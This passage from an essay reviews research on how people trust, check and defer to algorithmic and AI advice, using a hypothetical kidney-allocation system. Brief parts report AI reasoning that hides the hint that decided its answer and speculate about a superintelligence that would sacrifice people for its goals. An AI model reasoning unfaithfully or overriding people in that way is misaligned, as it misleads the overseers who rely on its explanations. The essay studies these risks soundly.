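People may also rely more on machines when the *task* is complex. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes a study in which the university's researchers asked 1,500 people to count the faces in photographs of crowds, and offered them suggestions from an algorithm and from other people. Participants relied more on the algorithm as the crowds grew.

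Relying more on an algorithm as a task gets harder can be reasonable. A person counting 20 faces in a picture might be off by one and do no worse than the algorithm, but with 5,000 faces the person might be off by 1,500 and the algorithm by 300. Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* quotes the researchers as finding that the effect persisted after they controlled for the quality of the advice and for the participants' accuracy and skill with numbers. Differences in skill do not fully explain the effect, though people may still have felt less sure of themselves as the crowds grew.

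The experiment used harder photographs but did not make the algorithm more opaque, so it does not show that people trust an algorithm more when it is opaque. It does suggest that the doctors would rely on the kidney system most in close cases, where the charts give them the least help in noticing a bad ranking. Aaron Schecter, one of the Georgia researchers, adds that people expect computers to be good at decisions that involve many numbers, such as loans, even when the result depends on social factors missing from those numbers. People may expect the same of the kidney system, since patients' records are also full of numbers.

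*Dice in the Black Box* (2018) examines people's trust in an algorithm whose responses were random. Participants wrote about their experiences while an "intelligent algorithm" called the E-meter appeared to interpret their feelings, and they were inclined to trust its responses. They could not see how the E-meter worked, and they had also heard that it was intelligent. Either could explain their trust. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group who saw the same random responses but were told that they came from a crude word counter.

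A machine may also gain authority by seeming *easy* to follow. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that when a language model displays its reasoning in ordinary sentences, people start to see it as a thinker. On their account, people defer to the model when they also believe that it knows more or reasons better than they do. They cite an earlier study of doctors in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

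Lack and colleagues ran no experiment and accept that displayed reasoning need not increase deference, but they would still actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. This seems too strong, because a doctor who reads the reasoning might notice that it gives Anna the wrong blood type. However, in Yanda Chen's tests with planted hints, reasoning that left out the hint behind the answer tended to be longer. If doctors trust longer explanations more, they may be most impressed by the ones that leave out what decided the ranking.

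Doctors may also think they understand a system when they don't. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain in detail how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found a similar illusion about political policies. Asking people to explain how a policy would work can reveal gaps in their knowledge, whereas asking for reasons to support it may make them more confident.

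A doctor who has read a tidy page about the kidney system could therefore wrongly feel that she understands it. The hospital could check by asking her to predict how the system will rank ten new pairs of patients. If she does no better than chance, the page has given her only the feeling of understanding.

### Rejecting what people cannot follow

There is also evidence that people avoid complex algorithms. Social media users, for instance, have complained of losing control and asked for simpler ways of ordering their feeds, such as newest first. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* attributes this to unpredictability, which often accompanies complexity, rather than to complexity itself. It argues that people can predict even a very complex algorithm if it works with concepts they can understand and apply themselves. Doctors might then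 accept a kidney allocation system with a million weights if it reliably put the closer tissue match first.

Buijsman noted that experiments have found both too little trust in machine advice and too much. Research summarised in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people relied more on systems that they believed, or had seen, to be more accurate. In algorithm aversion, a well-known form of distrust, people who see a program make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person who gave similar advice. Because error triggered the distrust in those experiments, they provide little evidence about complexity.

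People can reject an opaque decision without being biased. Someone who agrees with Maclure that institutions owe people public reasons can object to the kidney system on principle, however well it performs. They would be biased if their dislike of the system led them to underestimate how close Anna's tissue match was.

### From forecasts to moral decisions

Researchers can detect bias in forecasting experiments because they know the right answer, but no test can settle how much Ben's wait should count. The findings therefore apply most directly to the factual part of the kidney decision, such as how much doctors should trust a prediction that the kidney will last 14 years in Anna.

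People might behave differently when the judgement is a moral one. Participants in the forecasting experiment could earn at most ten cents per product for accuracy, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. People choosing between two patients might think harder, or might be keener to let a machine take the responsibility. In 2019 Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, so people could be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice than of its sales forecasts.

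In *Not seeing the (moral) forest for the trees?*, Ebrahimi and Matt (2023) studied something closer to a moral decision, using two online experiments on why employees approve discriminatory recommendations from data analysis software. More complex tasks generally made it easier for people to excuse their approval, for instance by comparing it with something worse. But the effect depended on the type of complexity. People were more inclined to dehumanise those affected when there were more of them, but less inclined when they had richer information about each one. The complexity was again in the task, so the experiments don't show what effect a more complex algorithm would have.

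To test whether complexity biases people's judgement, researchers would need programs that differ in complexity but give the same moral advice. They could write a hospital policy that settles which patient should get the kidney in each of 100 invented pairs. One program would pick the closer tissue match, and the other would be a large neural network. The researchers would choose pairs on which the programs agree, with both right under the policy in 80 pairs and wrong in 20. In those 20, the kidney should go to the patient with the worse match under the policy, because that patient had waited much longer.

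Participants would read the policy, choose a patient, see the program's recommendation and choose again. Everyone would hear that the program is right 80% of the time. Half would hear that it is simple and half that it is highly complex, and some people in each half would also see how it works. Comparing the two halves among people who don't see how it works would isolate the effect of believing that a program is complex. Comparing people who don't see how it works with those who do would show the effect of opacity. Other participants would do the same task with spare parts instead of patients, to test whether moral stakes change the result.

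Suppose that people who think the program is simple follow 90% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The people who think it is complex might respond in several ways:

| Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 50 points | More trust, but no less able to tell right from wrong |
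| 75% | 25% | 50 points | Less trust, but no less able to tell right from wrong |
| 90% | 60% | 30 points | Less able to notice wrong recommendations |

If each person judged only one pair, the researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

The researchers could add pairs like Anna and Ben, for which the policy gives no right answer, and still detect a bias. Once everyone knows that a program is right 80% of the time, its complexity is no evidence about which patient has the stronger claim. If more people gave Anna the kidney after hearing that the program recommending her was complex, something irrelevant would have changed their minds. This reasoning would not apply if they disapproved more strongly of the hospital for using a program that nobody could explain to Ben, because they might reasonably think the hospital owed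 him an explanation.

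## How people judge machine decisions, with and without explanations

An explanation helps a doctor judge the kidney ranking if it makes her more likely to accept a good ranking and to reject a bad one. If it makes her more likely to accept both, it has persuaded her without helping her judge. Most experiments on this question compare people who received an explanation with people who did not, so it matters how people judge a machine's decisions without an explanation.

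### The same act by a person and by a machine

For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues showed 5,904 people in the United States short scenarios, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a person was responsible, and the others read that a machine was. The researchers compared the two groups' ratings of harm, intention and moral wrongness.

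People judged machines mainly by the harm that resulted, and other people by harm and intention together. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo explains that the statistical model for human acts multiplies the two. With invented numbers on scales from 0 to 10, the wrongness of an act might be

for a person: harm × intention ÷ 10

for a machine: harm ÷ 2.

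A fatal overdose given by mistake might rate 8 for harm and 1 for intention. A nurse who gave it would score 0.8, and an automatic pump would score 4. If the overdose looked deliberate, with an intention of 9, the nurse would score 7.2 and the pump would still score 4. In the experiments, people likewise generally forgave humans more readily for accidents and machines more readily for harm that seemed intended.

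People who judge a machine by its results will not much mind if they don't know its motivating reasons, but they may also be too lenient when those reasons are bad. In scenarios about unfairness, such as biased hiring, participants judged humans more harshly than machines, mostly because they saw the humans' actions as more intentional. A surgeon who favoured patients from wealthy districts would probably cause more outrage than a system that did the same.

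The experiments describe how people judge, not how they should, and reading a short story is very different from running a transplant ward. The stories also included the outcome, whereas the doctors will not know for years how long the kidney lasts. Until then, they have only the charts, the system's past record and any explanation that comes with the ranking.

### Taking intelligence for goodness

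In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In several of them, people read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, then learned that a breakthrough had made him or it far more intelligent. They rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral than before.

Part of this is reasonable, because a more intelligent agent may well be better at understanding moral rules and predicting who will get hurt. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral motivation, or how much the agent cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. Ratings of moral motivation still rose, and by more for the machine. The effect size was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom, where 0.8 is conventionally considered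 large.

Whether it is a mistake to trust a system's moral judgement because it is clever depends partly on a philosophical dispute. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goals, whereas some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational agent would be motivated by moral reasons. Myers and Everett point out that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate training. Someone who is right to trust a current system because it is clever could therefore be wrong to trust the next one, if its developer skipped that training.

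Participants trusted OmegaAI more when it was more intelligent, but they did not see it as less dangerous. Even so, a doctor who reads an impressive argument for choosing Anna might conclude that the system also cares about Ben's interests, even though the argument is no evidence of that.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Two experiments compared moral advice that came with reasons and moral advice that did not, and they seem to disagree.

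*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people went along with a group that gave wrong answers. The 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to let one person die to save five, and rated the proposed act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary). A control group answered without influence. A second group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI system, which gave one group only its answers and gave the other a sentence or two of justification as well. In fact, a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers given to the three groups exposed to others' answers went against common moral norms.

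To measure conformity, the researchers calculated how far each person's ratings were, on average, from a set of "predicted" ratings:

distance = (|r₁ − p₁| + |r₂ − p₂| + … + |rₙ − pₙ|) ÷ n,

where *r* is the person's rating of a dilemma, *p* is the predicted rating, and *n* is the number of dilemmas. The average distance was 1.12 in the group with human actors, 1.23 when the machine gave reasons and 1.56 when it did not. The difference between the two machine groups had an effect size of 0.80 and is unlikely to be chance. Venerina and colleagues read a lower distance as more conformity, and conclude that a machine that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does.

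That conclusion depends on what the predicted ratings were, which the paper leaves unclear. The researchers derived them from the control group, but they also report that the scripted answers opposed the control group's. Suppose the control group rates pushing a man off a bridge at 2, while the scripted answer is 5. Someone who ignores the machine and answers 2 is 0 points from the control group and 3 from the script, and the distances are reversed for someone who follows the machine and answers 5. If the predicted ratings were the control group's own, a low distance would mean *less* conformity, and the machine's reasons would have made people more independent. If they were the reverse of the control group's, the researchers' interpretation would be right.

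Counting how often each participant agreed with the script on the 12 critical dilemmas would have been a simpler way to settle the question. The researchers planned to do this but do not report the result. It is also unclear which way the script's answers leaned. The researchers describe them as deontological, which usually means following rules such as a ban on killing, yet one of their sample justifications supports the option that "preserves more lives".

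Participants also wrote down an answer after speaking. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% when the machine gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. Venerina and colleagues infer that people only pretended to agree with the actors but were really persuaded by the machine's reasons. However, people who ignored the machine would also have given the same answer both times, and the researchers believe this happened when it gave no reasons. In the interviews, which are more helpful, people who had heard reasons tended to describe the machine as well informed about ethics, while one who had heard only answers called it "a soulless machine". Hearing reasons seems to have made people respect the machine more, whatever the effect on their ratings.

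*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used a single dilemma and a much clearer measure. Its 1,269 participants decided whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

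| Source of the advice | Argument included | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

ChatGPT's advice made a very large difference, but adding an argument made no significant difference to how many people followed it. Participants did find the advice more plausible with an argument, rating it 3.95 instead of 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people wanted a way out of a hard choice, took whatever advice they got, and found reasons for it afterwards, much as Haidt says people do with their own moral verdicts. If they are right, the argument only made people more comfortable with a verdict they would have accepted anyway.

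One familiar dilemma is a narrow basis for a general claim, and the arguments were a few sentences that ChatGPT wrote in 2022. Better arguments may have a larger effect. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it. The paper compares this with earlier findings that people give others' advice a weight of only 20–30%, but that weight measures how far people move towards advice, not how many switch sides. The study also had no group that received counterarguments from a human, so the effect may have little to do with machines.

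A reversal is not necessarily a failure of judgement either, because people should sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument against their view. Researchers have to vary the quality of the argument to find out whether people are judging it or just yielding to it.

### Noticing what is wrong with an explanation

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in an AI model's moral reasoning. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, and had a model write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict. They left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

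About 69% of people noticed a contradiction in the reasoning and 66% noticed an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Even the 39% overstates detection, because 15.5% also reported an error in reasoning that had none. Removing a step barely affected people's agreement with the verdict, which averaged 4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for intact reasoning. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made people less likely to notice errors, without increasing their agreement or trust.

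People who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. The correlation does not show whether people checked less because they liked the verdict or disagreed with it because they had found a mistake.

People's difficulty in noticing missing steps is a problem for the hospital, because unfaithful reasoning often leaves out what decided the matter. Most doctors would probably notice if a page in favour of Anna gave her two different blood types, but many might not notice if it never mentioned Ben's six years of waiting. Having another AI model check the page would not be enough, since the models that Park and colleagues tested were also much worse at detecting omissions than contradictions.

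With factual questions, researchers can count how often an explanation leads people to the right answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and a fictional AI system's answers to them. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Participants' overall accuracy |
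|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong answers. People did badly throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so they worked at least partly by persuasion. Sources made participants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as an aid to judgement should, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

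Persuasive explanations can still raise accuracy if the machine is usually right. In this experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the machine was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, so accuracy rose slightly overall even though the machine was wrong half the time. People whose cases the machine gets wrong are worse off, because a convincing explanation makes it less likely that anyone will notice the error.

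Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have been easier in other ways.

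*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a fully readable model, which leaves nothing out, avoids these problems. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people could also see the formula behind them, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment.

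People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the formula could have spotted this problem, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

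The likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the strange layout. When the researchers pointed out in a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model.

This complicates Rudin's case for readable models but doesn't refute it. An auditor who studies a rule in advance can notice that it counts asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, but a doctor who has the same rule in front of her while treating a patient may be too busy reading it to notice what is unusual about the patient. A hospital might do best to show auditors the rule and warn doctors when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

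### Who gets the blame

An explanation could change whom people hold responsible for a decision even if it does not change the decision. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post hoc explanations can draw blame away from the companies that design a system in two ways. First, on Scanlon's view, blaming someone means responding to the reasons they acted on, so a machine whose decisions come with reasons starts to look like something people can blame. Second, explanations can suggest that the people subject to a decision had control over it. If the hospital tells Ben that he would have come first had he lost ten kilos, missing out on the kidney begins to look like his own fault. The designers choose which explanations the system gives, so they could exploit both effects.

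Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants on harmful decisions by AI systems. Simple explanations did not change how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more but not the machine. How much they blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

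These studies did not measure blame for people in Ben's position, so the second part of the argument is still open. They do suggest that a bad explanation can lead people to blame the system's users, in this case the doctors. That seems fair if the doctors signed a page showing that postcode had decided the ranking. It would be much less fair if the page had left the postcode out. The hospital could then say that the doctors had received and approved the reasons, although few readers would have noticed the omission. In Hidalgo's experiments, however, people tended to move responsibility up the chain of command when an organisation delegated work to a machine, so the doctors might receive less of the blame.

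### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain from it, although the experiments so far might suggest that people do not examine explanations at all. They tested their claim in five studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

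Highlighting the route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, where checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall takes far less work than searching the maze. It did not do so in small mazes, because those were easy to solve anyway. When the researchers described the same route in words, as a long list of lefts and rights, people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

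Money mattered as well. People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If checking always catches an error and leads to the right exit, it is worth on average the chance of an error multiplied by the reward:

0.20 × 50 cents = 10 cents

0.20 × 1 cent = 0.2 cents.

Someone who finds a check mildly tedious might do it for ten cents but not for a fifth of a cent. The same reasoning may explain some of the disappointing results in other studies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for instance, paid their first participants a flat $2.50 regardless of how well they did.

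An explanation is therefore most likely to help when checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task, when a mistake shows up in the explanation itself, and when the person has enough reason to look. The maze routes fully met the second condition, because a bad answer always produced a visible fault. Moral reasoning seldom meets it. An argument for choosing the wrong patient can be free of contradictions and false statements, and the most common fault is a missing consideration, which a reader can't detect by checking only what the argument says.

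The hospital could change the page so that it does. If its policy names six considerations, including tissue match, waiting time and expected survival, the doctors could get a six-line form instead of an essay in favour of Anna. Each line would show the two patients' figures, where to find them in the charts and how many points the policy gives for them. A blank line would reveal an omission. If assessing both patients from scratch takes 30 minutes and checking the form takes three, even a tired doctor might check it. A four-page essay would save her no time, because she would have to read the charts anyway to find out what it had left out.

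Her incentives are harder to fix than the form, because she spends the three minutes and Ben gets most of the benefit. The hospital could ask her to record her own choice before she sees the ranking, as in the more successful apartment experiment. It could also slip in practice cases with deliberate faults, such as a wrong waiting time or a missing line, and compare how many faults doctors catch with the form, with the essay and with no explanation.

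## Whether to accept moral conclusions whose grounds no human can follow

A doctor can check the six-line form because she understands what every line refers to. Suppose the hospital later buys a much more capable system, and for ten years nearly all of its recommendations turn out well. Then it recommends throwing the kidney away instead of giving it to Anna or Ben. Either patient would probably gain years of life from the transplant, so the recommendation seems plainly wrong. The system has grounds for it, but no human could understand them, however patiently someone explained them.

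What the doctors should do depends partly on whether those grounds are factual or moral. *Are There Moral Experts*, a podcast interview with the philosopher Sarah McGrath, distinguishes impure moral deference, which is relying on someone else for the facts, from pure moral deference, which is relying on them for the moral judgement itself. Perhaps the system has detected signs of a virus that would kill the recipient and spread through the ward. The doctors already think it wrong to start an epidemic, so they would be relying on the system for facts, much as they rely on a laboratory, and its past predictions would be good evidence of its reliability.

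But suppose the doctors and the system agree about everything that would happen to Anna, Ben and everyone else, and the system still classifies both transplants as wrong. Following it would then be pure deference. The hospital could try to find out whether a disagreement is about facts by asking for the system's predictions separately from its recommendation. Many strange recommendations would probably turn out to depend on facts.

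### The case for following the better judge

People already let others settle some moral questions for them. In *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes doing this deliberately. He doesn't have time to work out what he should eat or buy, but he doesn't think ignoring such questions frees him from responsibility. So he relies on people who share his general outlook and know more than he does, and occasionally checks their reasoning. He also quotes Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, who thought people were so bad at deciding who should live and die that computers could easily do better. If they did, she thought, the real question would be whether people could ethically refuse to let them decide.

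The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defended a general argument for deference from an authority's track record. If the authority is more reliable than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its view in place of your own. Suppose that the system is right in 95% of two-way choices and a doctor in 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chances of the two kinds of disagreement are

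system right, doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

system wrong, doctor right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

The doctor and the system disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the system is right in 19 of those. If the doctor always follows the system, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy falls to 87.5%.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view about machines AI preemptionism. On this view, the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a belief rather than adding to them. Lange thinks the standard objections to such deference are even stronger when the authority is a machine. The machine may have missed something the user knows, but its success encourages people to assume its output already reflects everything relevant. It can also shape what people read and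 believe, which makes a corrupt source harder to recognise. A user who replaces her own reasons with an opaque output gets no other reasons in return.

Lange therefore prefers a total evidence account, in which the output counts heavily but as one reason among others. The user should normally defer, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
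- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The difference from preemptionism can matter a great deal. Suppose that the doctor is right 80% of the time overall but 99% of the time when she feels certain, and that the system is still right in 95% of those cases. If they disagree when she is certain, the chance that the system is right is

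(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

She should then follow her own judgement, even though the system is better on average. But she needs evidence that her certainty is this reliable. The Swedish clipboard experiment suggests that strong feeling alone is a poor guide.

None of Lange's four conditions is about certainty. A doctor who is sure that throwing away the kidney is wrong, but has no information the system lacked, must defer unless another condition applies. This makes the account closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The fourth condition is also hard to use when the doctors cannot see the system's grounds. The system has surely accounted for the fact that Ben may die without a kidney, but the doctors cannot tell whether it gave any weight to a promise a nurse made him that morning.

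Lange writes about expert fields such as medicine and finance, and accepts that few current systems meet the requirements even there. In the case of the discarded kidney, the first condition probably rules out deference. Ten years of good predictions validate the system as a predictor, but moral judgement is a different field, and deferring to the system there would require a record of moral success.

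### Doing right without understanding why

Even a good moral record might not be enough reason to accept a machine's moral conclusions. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills argued that people have strong reasons not to settle moral questions by taking someone's word. She imagined Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and realises that it raises moral issues. Eleanor asks a reliable friend instead of thinking about them herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. That involves being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong, to draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and to do the same in similar cases.

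A doctor who discarded the kidney only because the system recommended it would have none of these abilities. She could not tell Ben why, and she would not know what to do the next night if the patients were ten years younger, so she would have to ask the system each time.

Hills also thinks that understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger is in pain deserves more credit than someone who helps because a friend said to. People can still take advice from others, on Hills's view, if they think it through and accept it on its merits. This is sensible with a human adviser, but nobody could think through the grounds for discarding the kidney, so the doctors would have no good way to use the advice.

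David Enoch replied in 2014 that refusing to defer can be self-indulgent. He imagined a citizen who supports each war his government proposes and later regrets it, while a friend opposes each war from the start and turns out to be right. If the citizen trusts his own judgement over his friend's about the next war, he increases the risk that his country will kill people unjustly, for the sake of his own moral achievement. The people who might die have a much stronger interest in the decision than he has in understanding it. Paulina Sliwa had argued in 2012 that someone who defers can deserve moral credit, because a person who cares about doing right, doubts her own judgement and asks a wiser friend is responding well to her situation.

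Enoch's reply seems right about the value of moral credit. Anna and Ben would not want a worse decision so that their surgeon could act from purer motives. But the citizen has a good reason to trust his friend, because after each war he came to see for himself that the friend had been right. The doctors may never see for themselves that transplanting the kidney was wrong, because by assumption nobody will ever grasp why.

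*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation of why moral deference seems suspicious when people defer to experts about so much else. It compares moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone about as well placed to judge as oneself. If two equally good accountants reach different totals, neither should simply adopt the other's. If people distrust moral deference only because other people are rarely much better judges, a machine that was much better would remove the reason for distrust. Hills's objection would still apply, because Eleanor lacks understanding however wise her friend is.

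### Whether a moral truth can be out of everyone's reach

The dispute so far assumes that moral questions have answers the system could get right. Whether they do is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. The case for deferring to the system is much stronger on some metaethical views than on others.

Moral realists, as the philosopher Prabhpal Singh summarises their view, think that moral claims are true or false, that some are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. If realism is correct, there could be a moral truth that no human can grasp, just as there could be a true theorem with no proof short enough to read. The system might have found such a truth. The doctors' inability to follow it would then reflect their own limits and would not be evidence about what should be done with the kidney.

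In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath argues that discomfort with moral deference is a problem for realists. If moral facts are like other facts, deferring to a moral expert should seem as normal as deferring to a chemist, but to most people it does not. In *Ethics How Hard Can It Be* (2025), she discusses the related impression that morality is somehow accessible to everyone. Realists have to explain that impression while keeping a gap between what people think and what is true. Antirealists have less to explain because they try to narrow that gap.

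One way to narrow it is to hold that morality depends on what people could accept on reflection. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. If nobody can understand a principle that forbids both transplants, it is hard to see how Ben could be unreasonable in rejecting it. On a view like this, a conclusion whose grounds nobody can follow may have no authority over anyone, and there would be no deep truth about the kidney for the system to discover.

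Whether an ungraspable principle passes this test depends on what "could accept" means. It fails if the phrase means what Ben could accept after a month of careful thought. It might pass if the phrase means what Ben would accept with perfect information and unlimited intelligence, because that imaginary Ben can follow arguments that the real one cannot. The more a theory idealises people, the closer its answer comes to the realist's, and the less clear it is why the real Ben should care what such a different being would accept.

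A doctor who is unsure about metaethics can combine the possibilities. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to the view that ungraspable moral truths exist, and thinks that if they do, the system is 70% likely to be right about this one. The chance that there is such a truth and that the system has found it is

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

This may be too low to justify discarding a kidney that could save a life, but it would be more than enough if the system had advised something minor, such as waiting an hour.

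Realism does not settle what the doctors should do, either. Thomson's imaginary person was blameless for flipping the light switch only because nobody could have foreseen the harm. If a machine with a proven moral record had told the person not to touch the switch, "I couldn't understand why" would be a weak excuse. But an institution may owe people public reasons even when it is right. Maclure and Estlund could accept that the system had found a moral truth and still deny that the hospital may impose it on Ben.

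### An ethics of the machine's own

The system might also be applying a non-human morality. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the principles that engineers build into a machine from what he calls AI's own ethics. A machine would have its own ethics, even without consciousness, if it could work out for itself which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu compares the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. People attributed Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to its enormous search and human-written rules. Professional Go players learned new moves from AlphaGo and its successors, so it seemed natural to credit these programs with insight into the game.

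Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, partly on the grounds that they only predict the next piece of text. That is a weak reason, since models trained this way now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A better reason for caution is that nobody knows how much a model's moral statements affect what it does.

Lu expects that a superintelligent system's ethics would eventually diverge from human ethics, and that people might understand it no better than ants understand human morality. Two familiar theories seem to him to give little guidance in that case. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or outlook. Lu thinks relativism appeals to people because they can imagine sharing another culture's values if they had grown up in it, but nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. If there are moral facts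 that hold for everyone, as universal realists believe, and the machine is better at finding them, people seem to have no basis for resisting it, even if it would sacrifice them for its goals.

Relativism seems more useful here than Lu allows. A relativist doctor can say that discarding the kidney is right by the machine's standards and wrong by hers, and that she has no reason to adopt the machine's. This answers whether she should defer, though it would not help her if the machine could enforce its view. Realists have a response too, since they can accept that a superior mind *could* find moral facts more easily and still ask for evidence that this machine is trying to find them. High intelligence is not evidence of that, although participants in Myers and Everett's OmegaAI studies rated the system's moral motivation higher after learning that it had become more intelligent.

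Lu goes further and suggests that an ethics humans cannot understand would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. But a badly trained system would also produce moral conclusions that humans cannot understand. If the hospital's system began recommending that every third kidney be discarded, the doctors could not tell from the strangeness of the recommendation whether the system had surpassed them or was malfunctioning.

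It also wouldn't help much if the system explained what sort of claim it was making. According to Lu, if the machine presented its conclusions as commitments or policies rather than truths, people might find them too poorly grounded to justify a sacrifice. If it presented them as objective facts, people might doubt its access to those facts and resent its certainty. Either way, the doctors would need evidence from outside the system.

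### What could count as a moral record

Such evidence exists in mathematics. Jun-Yong Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the argument. They did not have to trust the company or the model. The same was true of Claude's short proof about invariant subspaces.

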